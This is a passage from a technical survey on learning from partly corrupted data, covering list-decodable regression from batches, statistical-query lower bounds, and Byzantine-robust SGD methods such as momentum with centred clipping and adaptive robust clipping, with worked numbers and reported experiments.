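$$y-\hat w\cdot x=(w^*-\hat w)\cdot x+\xi .$$

Replacing $y$ with $y-\hat w\cdot x$ gives a new regression problem with the smaller parameter $w^*-\hat w$. The average of $(y-\hat w\cdot x)x$ over a batch is minus the batch gradient at $\hat w$, so each round is a gradient step of size 1 with a list of possible gradients. If $\|w^*\|$ is at most $1000\sigma$, halving the error about ten times brings one candidate to within order $\sigma$ of $w^*$, and a last round reaches the final error.

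Each round uses new batches, so the proof does not need a bound that holds at every $w$. It also does not need clipping, because the noise is Gaussian and the features have bounded higher moments. But the proof requires the adversary to choose the bad batches without seeing the good samples, as in the model of Ng and colleagues.

### Pruning the list

Every candidate produces about $1/\alpha$ new ones per round. With $\alpha=0.01$, ten rounds would give $100^{10}=10^{20}$ candidates, so the algorithm prunes the list after each round. It keeps a candidate $w_1$ only if it can find weights for the batches that satisfy two conditions:

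- The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at least $0.9\,\alpha m$.
- For every candidate $w_2$ far from $w_1$, batches on which $w_1$ fails to have a strictly smaller total squared error than $w_2$ carry at most a fraction $\alpha/20$ of the weight.

The published version of the second condition swaps the two errors, but the proof that a good candidate survives uses the version given here.

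Two distant candidates cannot both have the smaller error on the same batch, so if both survive, their weights can overlap only slightly. At most $4/\alpha$ survivors can therefore all be far from one another. The algorithm keeps such a set and drops the rest. An adversarial batch with $x=0$ in every sample could belong to many clusters in the gradient method. Here it gives every candidate the same error, so it counts against all of them.

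A candidate near $w^*$ passes because it has a smaller error than any distant candidate on nearly every good batch. The test compares it only with distant candidates because another candidate near $w^*$ might fit half of the good batches slightly better.

### Batch size, error and cost

The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a list of order $1/\alpha$ parameters, at least one of which has an error of order $\sigma\alpha^{-3/k}/\sqrt n$. It assumes that $n$ is at least of order $\alpha^{-6/k}$ and that there are about $d^{O(k)}$ batches. These bounds omit factors that depend on $k$ and $Q$. The table compares the theorem with the result of Das and colleagues for $\alpha=0.01$, without constants or logarithms. The last column gives the power of $d$ in the number of batches each proof requires.

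| Method | Samples per batch | Error in units of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ | List length | Power of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Higher moments, $k=3$ | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| $k=6$ | 100 | 10 | 100 | 48 |
| $k=7$ | 52 | 7.2 | 100 | 56 |
| $k=8$ | 32 | 5.6 | 100 | 64 |
| $k=12$ | 10 | 3.2 | 100 | 96 |
| $k=24$ | 3.2 | 1.8 | 100 | 192 |

The list is shorter for every $k$, but the batch size and error improve only when $k$ is greater than 6. The threshold is this high because the exponent $3/k$ in the SoS algorithm's guarantee is six times the $1/(2k)$ that the moment argument suggests. With the smaller exponent, the gain would begin at $k=2$. The error also improves only when batch sizes are equal. At $n=1000$, the bound is $0.32\sigma$ for Das and colleagues and $0.10\sigma$ for $k=12$, but at the smallest batch size in each row it is about $\sigma$.

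The required batch size also contains the large factor $k^2Q^{2/k}$. Without $Q^{2/k}$, the smallest batch size for $\alpha=0.01$ would be about 1,400, near $k=14$, compared with about 2,800 for the bound of Das and colleagues, including its factor $\log^2(2/\alpha)$. But for Gaussian features $Q$ grows quickly with $k$. At $k=7$ it must bound the 28th moment, which is about $2\times10^{14}$, so $Q^{2/k}$ is about 12,000. The formula for the number of batches exceeds $10^{120}$ even for $d=10$. The theorem is therefore evidence that batches of order $1/\alpha$ are not a fundamental requirement, but it does not provide a practical method.

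If we treat $Q$ as a constant, letting $k$ grow with $\log(1/\alpha)$ lowers the batch size to order $\log^2(1/\alpha)$. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, meaning its exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem size.

### Many tiny batches and a few medium ones

Sources often differ greatly in size. For example, most viewers rate a few films, while a small number rate hundreds. Jain and colleagues make use of this in their work on subpopulations, using many batches of two samples and a small number of medium-sized batches, in addition to the one batch known to come from the chosen subpopulation.

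The tiny batches supply the small set of directions in which the algorithm looks for the chosen subpopulation's mean gradient. Two samples per batch are enough because the gradients $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two independent samples from subpopulation $i$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_1h_2^\top\big]=g_ig_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the mean gradient. With one sample, $\mathbb{E}[h_1h_1^\top]$ would also include the covariance of the gradient, which has the full dimension $d$ and would hide the signal. Averaging the products over all tiny batches estimates $\sum_ip_ig_ig_i^\top$, and the learner keeps the leading $\ell$ directions of this matrix. If there are $K$ subpopulations and the chosen one supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the batches, $\ell$ is the smaller of $K$ and a multiple of $1/\alpha$.

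The algorithm then uses the medium batches to estimate the gradient within these directions. For each batch, it computes the projected difference between the batch's average gradient and that of the known batch on two separate sets of samples. The expected inner product of the two differences equals the squared distance between the true projected means, so a large value indicates that the batch comes from a different subpopulation. The random error of this test is of order $\sqrt\ell/n$, so about $\sqrt\ell$ samples per batch are enough, compared with $\sqrt d$ without the projection. The algorithm then averages the gradients of the remaining batches on samples that it did not use for the test.

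To reach an error of a small constant times $\sigma$, the method needs the following numbers, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- $d/\alpha^2$ tiny batches;
- $\min(\sqrt K,1/\sqrt\alpha)/\alpha$ medium batches, each with $\min(\sqrt K,1/\sqrt\alpha)$ samples.

For $d=1000$, $\alpha=0.01$ and unlimited $K$, this means ten million batches of two samples and a thousand medium batches of ten. If no batch is known to be good, the learner can run the procedure from each of about $1/\alpha$ randomly chosen medium batches and return a list of the results.

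The method tolerates other subpopulations with arbitrary labels, but only if their features are bounded and the samples within each batch are drawn independently from one distribution. An adversary who breaks the independence can defeat the subspace step without extreme values. A batch of two samples with gradients $g$ and $-g$, where $g$ is the chosen subpopulation's mean gradient, contributes $-gg^\top$ to the sum. When such batches are as common as the good ones, their contributions cancel and the direction of $g$ disappears. Jain and colleagues leave corrupted batches to future work.

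The simulations include subpopulations but no adversary. The parameter has 100 dimensions, the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and each of 16 subpopulations supplies one sixteenth of the batches. There are 204,800 batches of two samples and 256 medium batches, whose size varies from 4 to 32 samples. The algorithm uses a new batch of 4 or 8 samples to pick a parameter from its list. The squared prediction error is then measured on another batch and averaged over ten runs. The simulations compare the algorithm with an earlier method by Kong and colleagues, which assumes that the features have the same Gaussian distribution in every subpopulation.

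When that assumption holds, the new method's plotted error is clearly lower than the earlier method's at every medium batch size. When each subpopulation has its own covariance matrix with eigenvalues between 1 and 4, the earlier method fails completely and the new one works about as well as before. These results support the claim that medium batches can be much smaller than $d$, but the experiments do not test robustness to corruption.

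### Evidence that batches cannot be much smaller

At $n=1$, the known algorithms for regression when only a minority of the data is good take time $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\alpha)}$. Diakonikolas and four co-authors proved in 2021 that *statistical query (SQ)* algorithms cannot avoid complexity of this kind. An SQ algorithm accesses the data only through queries for the expected value of a function of one sample, each answered to within a set tolerance. Many methods based on averages, including gradient descent, fit this description.

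An SQ lower bound does not rule out every fast algorithm. For example, SQ algorithms cannot efficiently learn parities, but Gaussian elimination learns them easily from noise-free data. A parity records whether the number of ones in a hidden set of bits is odd. The bound also concerns computation, so a slow search could still succeed with a moderate number of samples.

Diakonikolas and colleagues extend this evidence to small batches. If a learner groups single samples, each good with probability $\alpha_1$, into batches of $n$, each batch is entirely good with probability $\alpha=\alpha_1^n$. With $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $n=5$, $\alpha$ is 0.00001. If an algorithm as efficient as the one in their theorem worked for batches of size $c\log(1/\alpha)$ with a small constant $c$, this grouping would solve the single-sample problem in quasi-polynomial time, which conflicts with the SQ bound.

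The argument therefore suggests that efficient algorithms need $n$ at least of order $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.01$, that is only about five samples, far below $1/\alpha=100$. For $n$ between $\log(1/\alpha)$ and $\log^2(1/\alpha)$, there is no algorithm with a guarantee and no comparable evidence of hardness.

### Smaller errors when most batches are good

When a majority of batches are good, some learning is possible at any batch size. If the gradients are only assumed to have bounded variance, the best rate for the error is $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$. Discrete distributions allow a better rate. Qiao and Valiant proved that the best achievable error in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) note in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted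 Batches* that an error of order $\varepsilon$ is unavoidable at $n=1$.

The improvement is possible because the variance of an honest batch follows from its mean. If an event has probability $p$, the fraction of a good batch in which it occurs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The learner can therefore look for a much smaller excess than the doubling that an adversary could hide earlier. Honest frequencies also have light tails, so a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the good batches can account for only about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)/n$ of the variance. If the learner tolerates no more excess than this, adversarial batches can lie at most about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)/n}$ from the mean, and they shift the average by at most

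$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}} .$$

Jain and Orlitsky reach this error in polynomial time. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $n=256$, it is about 0.0013 ignoring constants, compared with 0.0006 for the optimum and 0.006 for $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), their estimator needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ batches for each possible value of the data, up to logarithmic factors, which is ten million batches for 1,000 possible values at this $\varepsilon$.

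Efficient algorithms may be unable to avoid the remaining factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) proves a statistical query (SQ) lower bound for this problem. When $n\ge\log(1/\varepsilon)$, no SQ algorithm can achieve a uniformly smaller order of error under any fixed polynomial limits on the number and accuracy of its queries.

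Kamath and colleagues also reach the same error with a new sum-of-squares (SoS) algorithm of degree 6. They require the excess covariance matrix $E$ to lie below a diagonal matrix whose entries $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_s$ have a small sum. For any vector $v$ with entries $\pm1$, this gives $v^\top Ev\le\sum_j\lambda_j$. A distribution over $s$ values has $2^s$ events, and this one condition bounds the excess variance of all of them. The good batches may also come from slightly different distributions. If each distribution is within $\omega$ of the target in total variation, the error rises by at most order $\omega$.

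In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) obtain a similar improvement for gradients. They run gradient descent with a filter and use the covariance within individual batches to work out how much honest batch gradients should vary. If the sample gradients have tails as light as a Gaussian's, the error due to corruption is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ over a broad range of settings, up to logarithmic factors. This matches their lower bound. However, Su and Xu pointed out that linear regression does not strictly satisfy the assumption about tails. Tian and colleagues also show that several popular methods, which pull the batches' separate estimates towards a common centre or discard outliers by a score, can have an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, which is a hundred times $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ when $d=10{,}000$.

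## Combining gradients from partly corrupted workers in SGD

The methods so far start from a fixed set of batches. In distributed training, $m$ workers, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of which are Byzantine, each send a server a new batch gradient at every step. If honest workers use new data each time, concentration is easier to prove. The server can also track each worker over thousands of steps, which exposes corruption too small to detect in a single step.

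### Fresh data and martingales

At step $t$ the server sends out the current parameter $w_t$, and each good worker $j$ returns a batch gradient $g_{j,t}$ computed on $n$ new samples. The adversary may have influenced $w_t$, but only before the workers drew these samples. Given $w_t$, the good gradients are therefore independent with mean $\nabla F(w_t)$, where $F$ is the expected loss under the true distribution. A concentration bound for each fixed $w$ separately is then enough. The uniform bound needed $d^2$ samples because $w$ could line up with one of the samples, which $w_t$ cannot be chosen to do here.

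Errors from different steps still depend on each other, since each error affects every later $w_t$. Let $X_t = g_{j,t}-\nabla F(w_t)$ be the error of good worker $j$. The expected value of $X_t$ given the past is zero, so the expected next value of the running total of errors equals its current value. A running total with this property is called a *martingale*. When we expand the expected squared length of $X_1+\dots+X_T$, the product of $X_s$ and a later $X_t$ contributes nothing, because $X_t$ averages to zero once $X_s$ is known. The typical length of the total therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, as it would for independent errors.

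Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a high-probability version of this fact, which Pinelis proved in 1994. If $\|X_t\|\le M$ at every step, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|X_1+\dots+X_T\|\;\le\;M\sqrt{2T\log(2/\delta)} .$$

The bound does not depend on the dimension. For $M=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, the total is at most 390, whereas a worker that adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step accumulates 1,000.

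### When workers reuse their data

The martingale argument fails if each worker computes every gradient on the same $n$ local samples, because $w_t$ then depends on those samples. The proof again needs a bound that holds at every $w$.

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, a revision of the paper discussed earlier, prove such a bound for $N=nm$ samples in total and at most $q\le m/4$ Byzantine workers. The server runs a filter on the $m$ gradients in every round and takes a step along the result. They assume that the expected loss is strongly convex and that sample gradients have sub-exponential tails. If $N$ is at least of order $d^2\log^8(Nd)$, then for linear regression with $\Sigma=I$, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

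$$\|w_t-w^*\|\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac{15}{16}\Big)^t\|w_0-w^*\|+\sqrt{\frac qN}+\sqrt{\frac dN} .$$

The first term halves about every 11 rounds. The term $\sqrt{d/N}$ is the usual error of estimating $d$ parameters from $N$ samples, which is present even without an adversary. Since $q=\varepsilon m$ and $N=nm$,

$$\sqrt{\frac qN}=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon m}{nm}}=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{n}},$$

which is the familiar rate of the hidden shift, with $\sigma$ treated as a constant. Byzantine workers therefore increase the error by at most a constant factor as long as there are no more of them than parameters. For 10,000 workers with 100 samples each, $d=1000$ and $q=100$, the corruption term is 0.01 and the ordinary error is 0.032. An earlier method by Chen, Su and Xu has a bound of order $\sqrt{dq/N}$, which is 0.32 here.

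The main technical step is a new inequality for the norm of a matrix $A$ whose columns are the errors of the good gradients at some $w$. The squared norm divided by $m$ is the largest mean squared error in any direction. The bound on $\|A\|$ must hold at every point of a net over $w$, so it may fail at each point with probability only about $e^{-d}$. At that probability, for sub-exponential columns of constant scale, the standard inequality bounds $\|A\|^2/m$ by order $d+d^2/m$, while the inequality of Su and Xu gives order $1+d^2/m$, up to logarithms in the $d^2/m$ term. When each column averages $n$ samples, the two terms in the new bound become $1/n$ and $d^2/(mn^2)$, so the second is $d^2/N$ times the first. This ratio explains the requirement on $N$, which Su and Xu show is unavoidable, apart from logarithms, for a uniform covariance bound in linear regression.

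In the example, $\log^8(Nd)$ alone is about $3\times10^{10}$, so the theorem describes how the error scales rather than how much data a real system needs.

### Expelling workers by their running totals

A server could have every worker use enough fresh samples at each step to make its gradient accurate, and then take a median of the gradients. Alistarh and colleagues point out that to bring the loss within $\gamma$ of its minimum, each worker would then need about $1/\gamma^2$ samples in each of at least $1/\gamma$ steps. For $\gamma=0.01$, that is at least about a million samples per worker.

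Their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, takes one sample per worker and step and compares running totals instead. The loss must be convex, every good gradient must lie within $M$ of its mean with certainty, and the search stays within a distance $D$ of the starting point $w_1$. The server keeps two totals for each worker:

$$B_j=\sum_{s=1}^t g_{j,s},\qquad A_j=\sum_{s=1}^t g_{j,s}\cdot(w_s-w_1).$$

It compares $A_j$ with the median of these numbers over all workers. For $B_j$, which is a vector, it uses as a centre any worker's total that lies close to more than half of the others. With $\Lambda=\log(16mT/\delta)$, it expels worker $j$ for good if any of the following happens:

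- $B_j$ is more than $4M\sqrt{T\Lambda}$ from the centre;
- $A_j$ is more than $4DM\sqrt{T\Lambda}$ from the median;
- the worker's current gradient is more than $4M$ from a centre of the current gradients.

Pinelis's inequality shows that, with high probability, all good workers pass every test at every step.

The server needs both totals because the damage from an error $e_s$ depends on where $w_s$ is. In the convergence proof, each error enters through its product with $w_s-w^*$, and

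$$\sum_s e_s\cdot(w_s-w^*)=\sum_s e_s\cdot(w_s-w_1)+\Big(\sum_s e_s\Big)\cdot(w_1-w^*).$$

The server does not know $w^*$, but the test on $A_j$ limits the first sum and the test on $B_j$ limits the second. If the server checked only $B_j$, then in one dimension a worker could push right whenever $w_s$ is to the right of $w_1$ and left whenever it is to the left. Its errors could cancel in $B_j$ while they accumulate in $A_j$.

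Some Byzantine workers may avoid expulsion, but their average error per step is at most $10M\sqrt{\Lambda/T}$. For 100 workers, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 0.46 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after a million. A worker with a constant shift of 0.1 may therefore avoid expulsion in a run of 10,000 steps, but not in a run of a million.

For a smooth loss with smoothness constant $L$, the average $\bar w$ of the parameters satisfies

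$$F(\bar w)-F(w^*)\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{LD^2}{T}+\frac{DM\sqrt \Lambda}{\sqrt{mT}}+\frac{\varepsilon DM\sqrt \Lambda}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

Only the last term comes from the adversary, and Alistarh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve it by more than logarithmic factors. This term exceeds the ordinary random error when $\varepsilon>1/\sqrt m$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 300 samples per worker instead of a million for $m=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$.

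The error now vanishes as $T$ grows, because a worker observed for $T$ steps is in effect a batch of $T$ samples. Like the error of Tian and colleagues, it is proportional to $\varepsilon$ rather than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, because bounded noise has no rare huge values. But assuming bounded noise also rules out Gaussian noise.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* extends the approach to non-convex losses but still assumes bounded noise. According to *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), the extended algorithm either removes suspected workers permanently, which is risky, or clears the list of suspects at regular intervals, which makes the result sensitive to the interval's length.

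### Why rules without memory fail

The usual aggregation rules, including medians, trimmed means and filters, use only the current gradients. Byzantine workers can make the all-zero population from earlier look like the skewed one at every step and every $w$. A server that ignores who sent each gradient will therefore have an error of at least 0.016 in one of the two cases, however long training lasts.

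A server that records which worker sent each gradient can distinguish the skewed population from the attacked one within a few steps. In both, about a tenth of the gradients are unusually large. In the attacked population, the same workers send them at every step, whereas in the skewed population they come from different workers each time, and the chance that a given worker sends ten large gradients in a row is less than one in ten billion.

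Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this idea. Let $\nu^2$ be a bound on the expected squared length of a good batch gradient's error, which is $\sigma^2d/n$ in linear regression at $w^*$ with $\Sigma=I$. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose output stays the same when the workers' names are shuffled separately at each step. If $\varepsilon m\ge 4(1+\log T)$, then for some $\mu$-strongly convex loss, the algorithm's expected excess loss after $T$ steps is at least of order $\varepsilon\nu^2/\mu$. For one-dimensional regression, this again means an error in $w$ of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, where $n$ includes only the samples in a single step.

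Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If the adversary can control a different set of workers at each step, still a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. An attacker who can rejoin under new names has the same advantage, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. Su and Xu allow the set of Byzantine workers to change, but their workers hold only $n$ samples each for the whole run, so an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$ is the best they could expect anyway.

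### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues give the server a memory without expelling anyone. Each good worker sends a moving average of its gradients, called its *momentum*, in place of the latest gradient:

$$p_{j,t}=(1-\beta)\,g_{j,t}+\beta\,p_{j,t-1}.$$

Momentum with coefficient $\beta$ between 0 and 1 averages gradients over roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. If the mean gradient changes little over that time, the variance of an honest worker's momentum vector settles at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times that of a single gradient, while a constant shift keeps its full size. With $\beta=0.99$, the honest standard deviation falls by a factor of 14, so the earlier hidden shift of 3.3 standard deviations grows to about 47 of the new, smaller standard deviations.

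The server then combines the momentum vectors by *centred clipping*. It starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous step's result, and computes

$$v\;\leftarrow\;v+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(p_{j,t}-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\kappa}{\|p_{j,t}-v\|}\right).$$

This is norm clipping applied to the distance from $v$ instead of from zero. Each Byzantine worker can move $v$ by at most $\kappa/m$, so together they can move it by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces this effect but distorts the honest average more. Suppose $v$ is already at the true mean and the honest errors have expected squared length $\nu^2$. Clipping shortens only errors longer than $\kappa$, so the average length it removes is at most $\nu^2/\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=\nu/\sqrt\varepsilon$ makes both bounds equal to $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\nu$.

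In general $v$ starts elsewhere, so the server may have to repeat the update. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the good vectors and $\rho^2$ a bound on the expected squared distance between any two of them. For $\varepsilon\le0.1$ and suitable clipping levels, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $\ell$ repetitions

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_\ell-\bar p\|^2\;\le\;3\,(9.7\,\varepsilon)^\ell\;\mathbb{E}\|v_0-\bar p\|^2+4000\,\varepsilon\rho^2 .$$

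If the starting guess is within about $\rho$ of $\bar p$, one repetition is enough. The bound has the optimal rate in $\varepsilon$, but its constant is too large to be useful. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it allows a root-mean-square error of $6.3\rho$, which is larger than the error from using a single good worker's vector. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant.

The bound also depends on the total variance over all coordinates. When $\Sigma=I$, the error from corruption, before momentum is applied, is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d/n}$. A filter with enough workers has error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, which is 100 times smaller when $d=10{,}000$. No rule that assumes only a bound on the total variance can do better than centred clipping, since all of the variance might lie in one direction. But centred clipping needs much less computation than a filter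 and is easy to add to existing systems.

For the whole training run, the guarantee requires a smooth loss and gradients with bounded variance, but not convexity or bounded noise. Treating the smoothness and the initial loss as constants, and ignoring terms that shrink faster with $T$, it is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2}{T}\Big(\frac1m+\varepsilon\Big)} .$$

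The right side goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the combination avoids the lower bound for rules without memory. The theorem ties momentum to the step size, with $1-\beta=8L\eta$, to keep old gradients relevant. For $m=25$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the factor in brackets is 0.24, compared with 0.04 without an adversary, so reaching the same bound takes six times as many steps, again ignoring constants. A variance-reduced form of momentum improves the dependence on $T$ from $T^{-1/2}$ to $T^{-2/3}$.

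Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers and batches of 32. Five workers were Byzantine in most of the attacks, which included "a little is enough" and label flipping, where workers compute gradients on false labels. Eleven were in an attack that tries to reverse the average gradient. Without momentum, the "a little is enough" attack clearly reduced the accuracy of every rule, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum was the best in almost every test. Against "a little is enough" and the reversal attack, its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers. They report only that they repeated each experiment at least twice, so small differences between rules are weak evidence that one is better.

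Another of their experiments had no attackers. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with each class half as common as the one before and one sample per batch. Rules based on medians reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they treated gradients from rarer classes as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem.

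### When honest workers hold different data

In that experiment, every worker still drew from the same distribution. In federated learning, phone users type different words and hospitals treat different patients, so each good worker $j$ has its own expected loss $F_j$ and mean gradient. The goal is usually to minimize the good workers' average loss $F_G$. Larger batches make each worker's gradient more accurate, but they don't reduce the differences between the workers' mean gradients.

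When honest workers have different data, an error remains even with unlimited data. Suppose $x=1$, there is no label noise, and up to 20% of the workers may be Byzantine. The server receives gradients consistent with $w^*=1$ from 20% of the workers and with $w^*=0$ from the other 80%. If the 20% are Byzantine, the right answer is 0. But they may be honest workers with unusual data, while another 20% are Byzantine and send the same gradients as the majority. A quarter of the honest workers then have their minimum at 1, and the average honest loss is smallest at 0.25. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so any answer is off by at least 0.125 in one of them. Tracking each worker's gradients over time does not help either, because honest workers with unusual data differ from the majority at every step, just as consistent attackers do.

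A standard condition measures how much the honest workers differ. For constants $H$ and $B$ and every $w$,

$$\frac1{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}\|\nabla F_j(w)-\nabla F_G(w)\|^2\;\le\;H^2+B^2\,\|\nabla F_G(w)\|^2 .$$

The constant $H$ covers differences that remain at the best common parameter, and $B$ covers differences that grow away from it, for example because the workers' features have different second-moment matrices. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, recall a lower bound from their earlier work. Under this condition alone, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length at the final parameter below

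$$\frac14\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{1-(2+B^2)\,\varepsilon}\,H^2,$$

and if $\varepsilon\ge1/(2+B^2)$, no algorithm can guarantee any bound. In the example, $B=0$ and $H^2=3/16$ when the unusual workers are honest. The formula gives $1/64$, which is exactly $0.125^2$. With $B=1$, the largest tolerable fraction of Byzantine workers falls from one half to one third, and with $B=2$ to one sixth.

This floor does not depend on the number of samples $n$. Robust gradient descent can reach it up to a constant factor if $\varepsilon$ is not too close to the limit. Good aggregation rules for this are the trimmed mean and a median combined with *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which first replaces each gradient with an average of the gradients closest to it.

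### A clipping threshold that follows the gradients

Many experiments with robust aggregation also clip the workers' gradients at a fixed norm. Allouah and colleagues show that this can remove the aggregation rule's guarantee. A rule is robust with coefficient $r$ if, for every set $S$ of $(1-\varepsilon)m$ workers, the squared distance between its output and the average over $S$ is at most $r$ times the variance within $S$. Suppose all honest workers send the same gradient $g$, of length $2\kappa$. Their variance is zero, so a robust rule must return $g$. After clipping at $\kappa$, every honest worker contributes $g/2$, so the rule returns $g/2$. The squared error is then $\kappa^2$, while the variance of the original honest gradients is zero, so clipping followed by the rule is not robust for any finite $r$.

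Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), takes the threshold from the gradients themselves. If the server wants to tolerate $q=\varepsilon m$ Byzantine workers, it works as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ gradients by length.
2. Compute $k=2q(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded down.
3. Clip the $k$ longest gradients to the length of the next longest, then apply the robust rule.

With 15 workers and $q=3$, the formula gives 4.8, which rounds down to 4, so the server shortens the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth longest. The server needs no estimate of the noise or of the differences between workers.

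For $\varepsilon<1/2$, $k$ is smaller than the number of honest workers, so at least one honest gradient always stays unclipped. This rules out the failure above. If clipping shortens some honest gradients but not others, the honest gradients must differ in length, and their variance is large enough to account for the error. Allouah and colleagues prove that ARC raises the coefficient from $r$ to at most

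$$r+\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\;\le\;3r .$$

The last step holds because no rule has a coefficient below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

In the worst case, then, ARC may triple the coefficient. Its advantage is that it limits the length of the combined gradient. Since $k$ is at least $q$, the $k+1$ longest gradients include an honest one, so the threshold is never above the length of the longest honest gradient. The combined gradient cannot be longer than that. If training starts at a point where honest gradients are small, Byzantine workers cannot move the model far in a few steps.

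For such a start, Allouah and colleagues prove that ARC can achieve an error below the floor given above, which applies to arbitrary starting points. However, the theorem covers only values of $\varepsilon$ very close to the limit $1/(2+B^2)$. They calculate that this range, expressed as a number of Byzantine workers, has length $m/\big((2+B^2)\Psi\big)$, where $\Psi$ is at least 640. With 17 workers, the range is shorter than 0.02, so it will rarely contain a whole number. The theorem therefore explains little about their experiments, which use between 11 and a few dozen workers.

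In those experiments, ARC helps most when the honest data differ strongly. Allouah and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 under five attacks, including label flipping and sign flipping, where workers send the honest gradient with the opposite sign. They recorded the highest test accuracy during training for each attack and report the lowest of the five. This measure is somewhat generous because it assumes that training stops when test accuracy peaks.

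On MNIST with 10 honest workers and one Byzantine worker, ARC raised accuracy from below 65% without clipping to just under 98% when the honest workers' data differed strongly, and from about 15% to above 85% in the most extreme setting. When the data differed only moderately, ARC made little difference with up to three Byzantine workers, but with seven it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

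*The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for four rules on CIFAR-10 with one Byzantine worker among 17. All four include nearest-neighbour mixing. Multi-Krum selects gradients that lie close to many others. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 76.5% accuracy when the data differed less and 70% when they differed more.

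| Aggregation rule | Less different data: no clipping | With ARC | More different data: no clipping | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

After ARC, the four rules differ by less than three percentage points in each setting, so on this task clipping matters more than the choice of rule.

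Fixed thresholds were unreliable in practice too. In tests on MNIST with 15 workers and thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20, a threshold of 2 worked best when the workers' data differed strongly, but 20 was much better when the differences were extreme. Adding a fourth Byzantine worker reduced the accuracy at threshold 2 to below 50%. That threshold also worked well against sign flipping, but training collapsed under label flipping. ARC matched or beat the best fixed threshold in every configuration.

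To test the role of the starting point, Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. ARC's advantage shrank as the factor grew and disappeared at 5, where accuracy was about 10%. Training without attackers was similarly poor at that factor, so the result only partly supports their explanation, because a bad start may have made the task too hard for any method.

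## Clipped SGD on a stream with corrupted gradients

A server can expose Byzantine workers by tracking each one over many steps. A single learner reading a stream does not know who sent each gradient and cannot compare many gradients at the same $w$. It can still use norm clipping with a threshold $\kappa$. At step $t$ it receives a gradient $g_t$, from one sample or a small batch, and moves against the clipped gradient, $\mathrm{clip}(g_t)$:

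$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\mathrm{clip}(g_t) .$$

With clipping at $\kappa$, a corrupted gradient moves $w$ by at most $\eta_t\kappa$. In the earlier example with $w^*=2$, one batch in a thousand had labels of $-7000$, and unclipped SGD settled near $-5$. If the same batches arrive in random order and the learner clips at $\kappa=8$, the average step is zero when $0.999\,(w-2)+0.001\cdot 8=0$, or $w\approx 1.992$.

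### Clipping bias and a bounded martingale

The *tail order* $s$, with $1<s\le2$, says how much we assume about the gradient noise. Only its $s$-th moment has to be bounded:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t-\nabla F(w_t)\|^s\le\nu^s .$$

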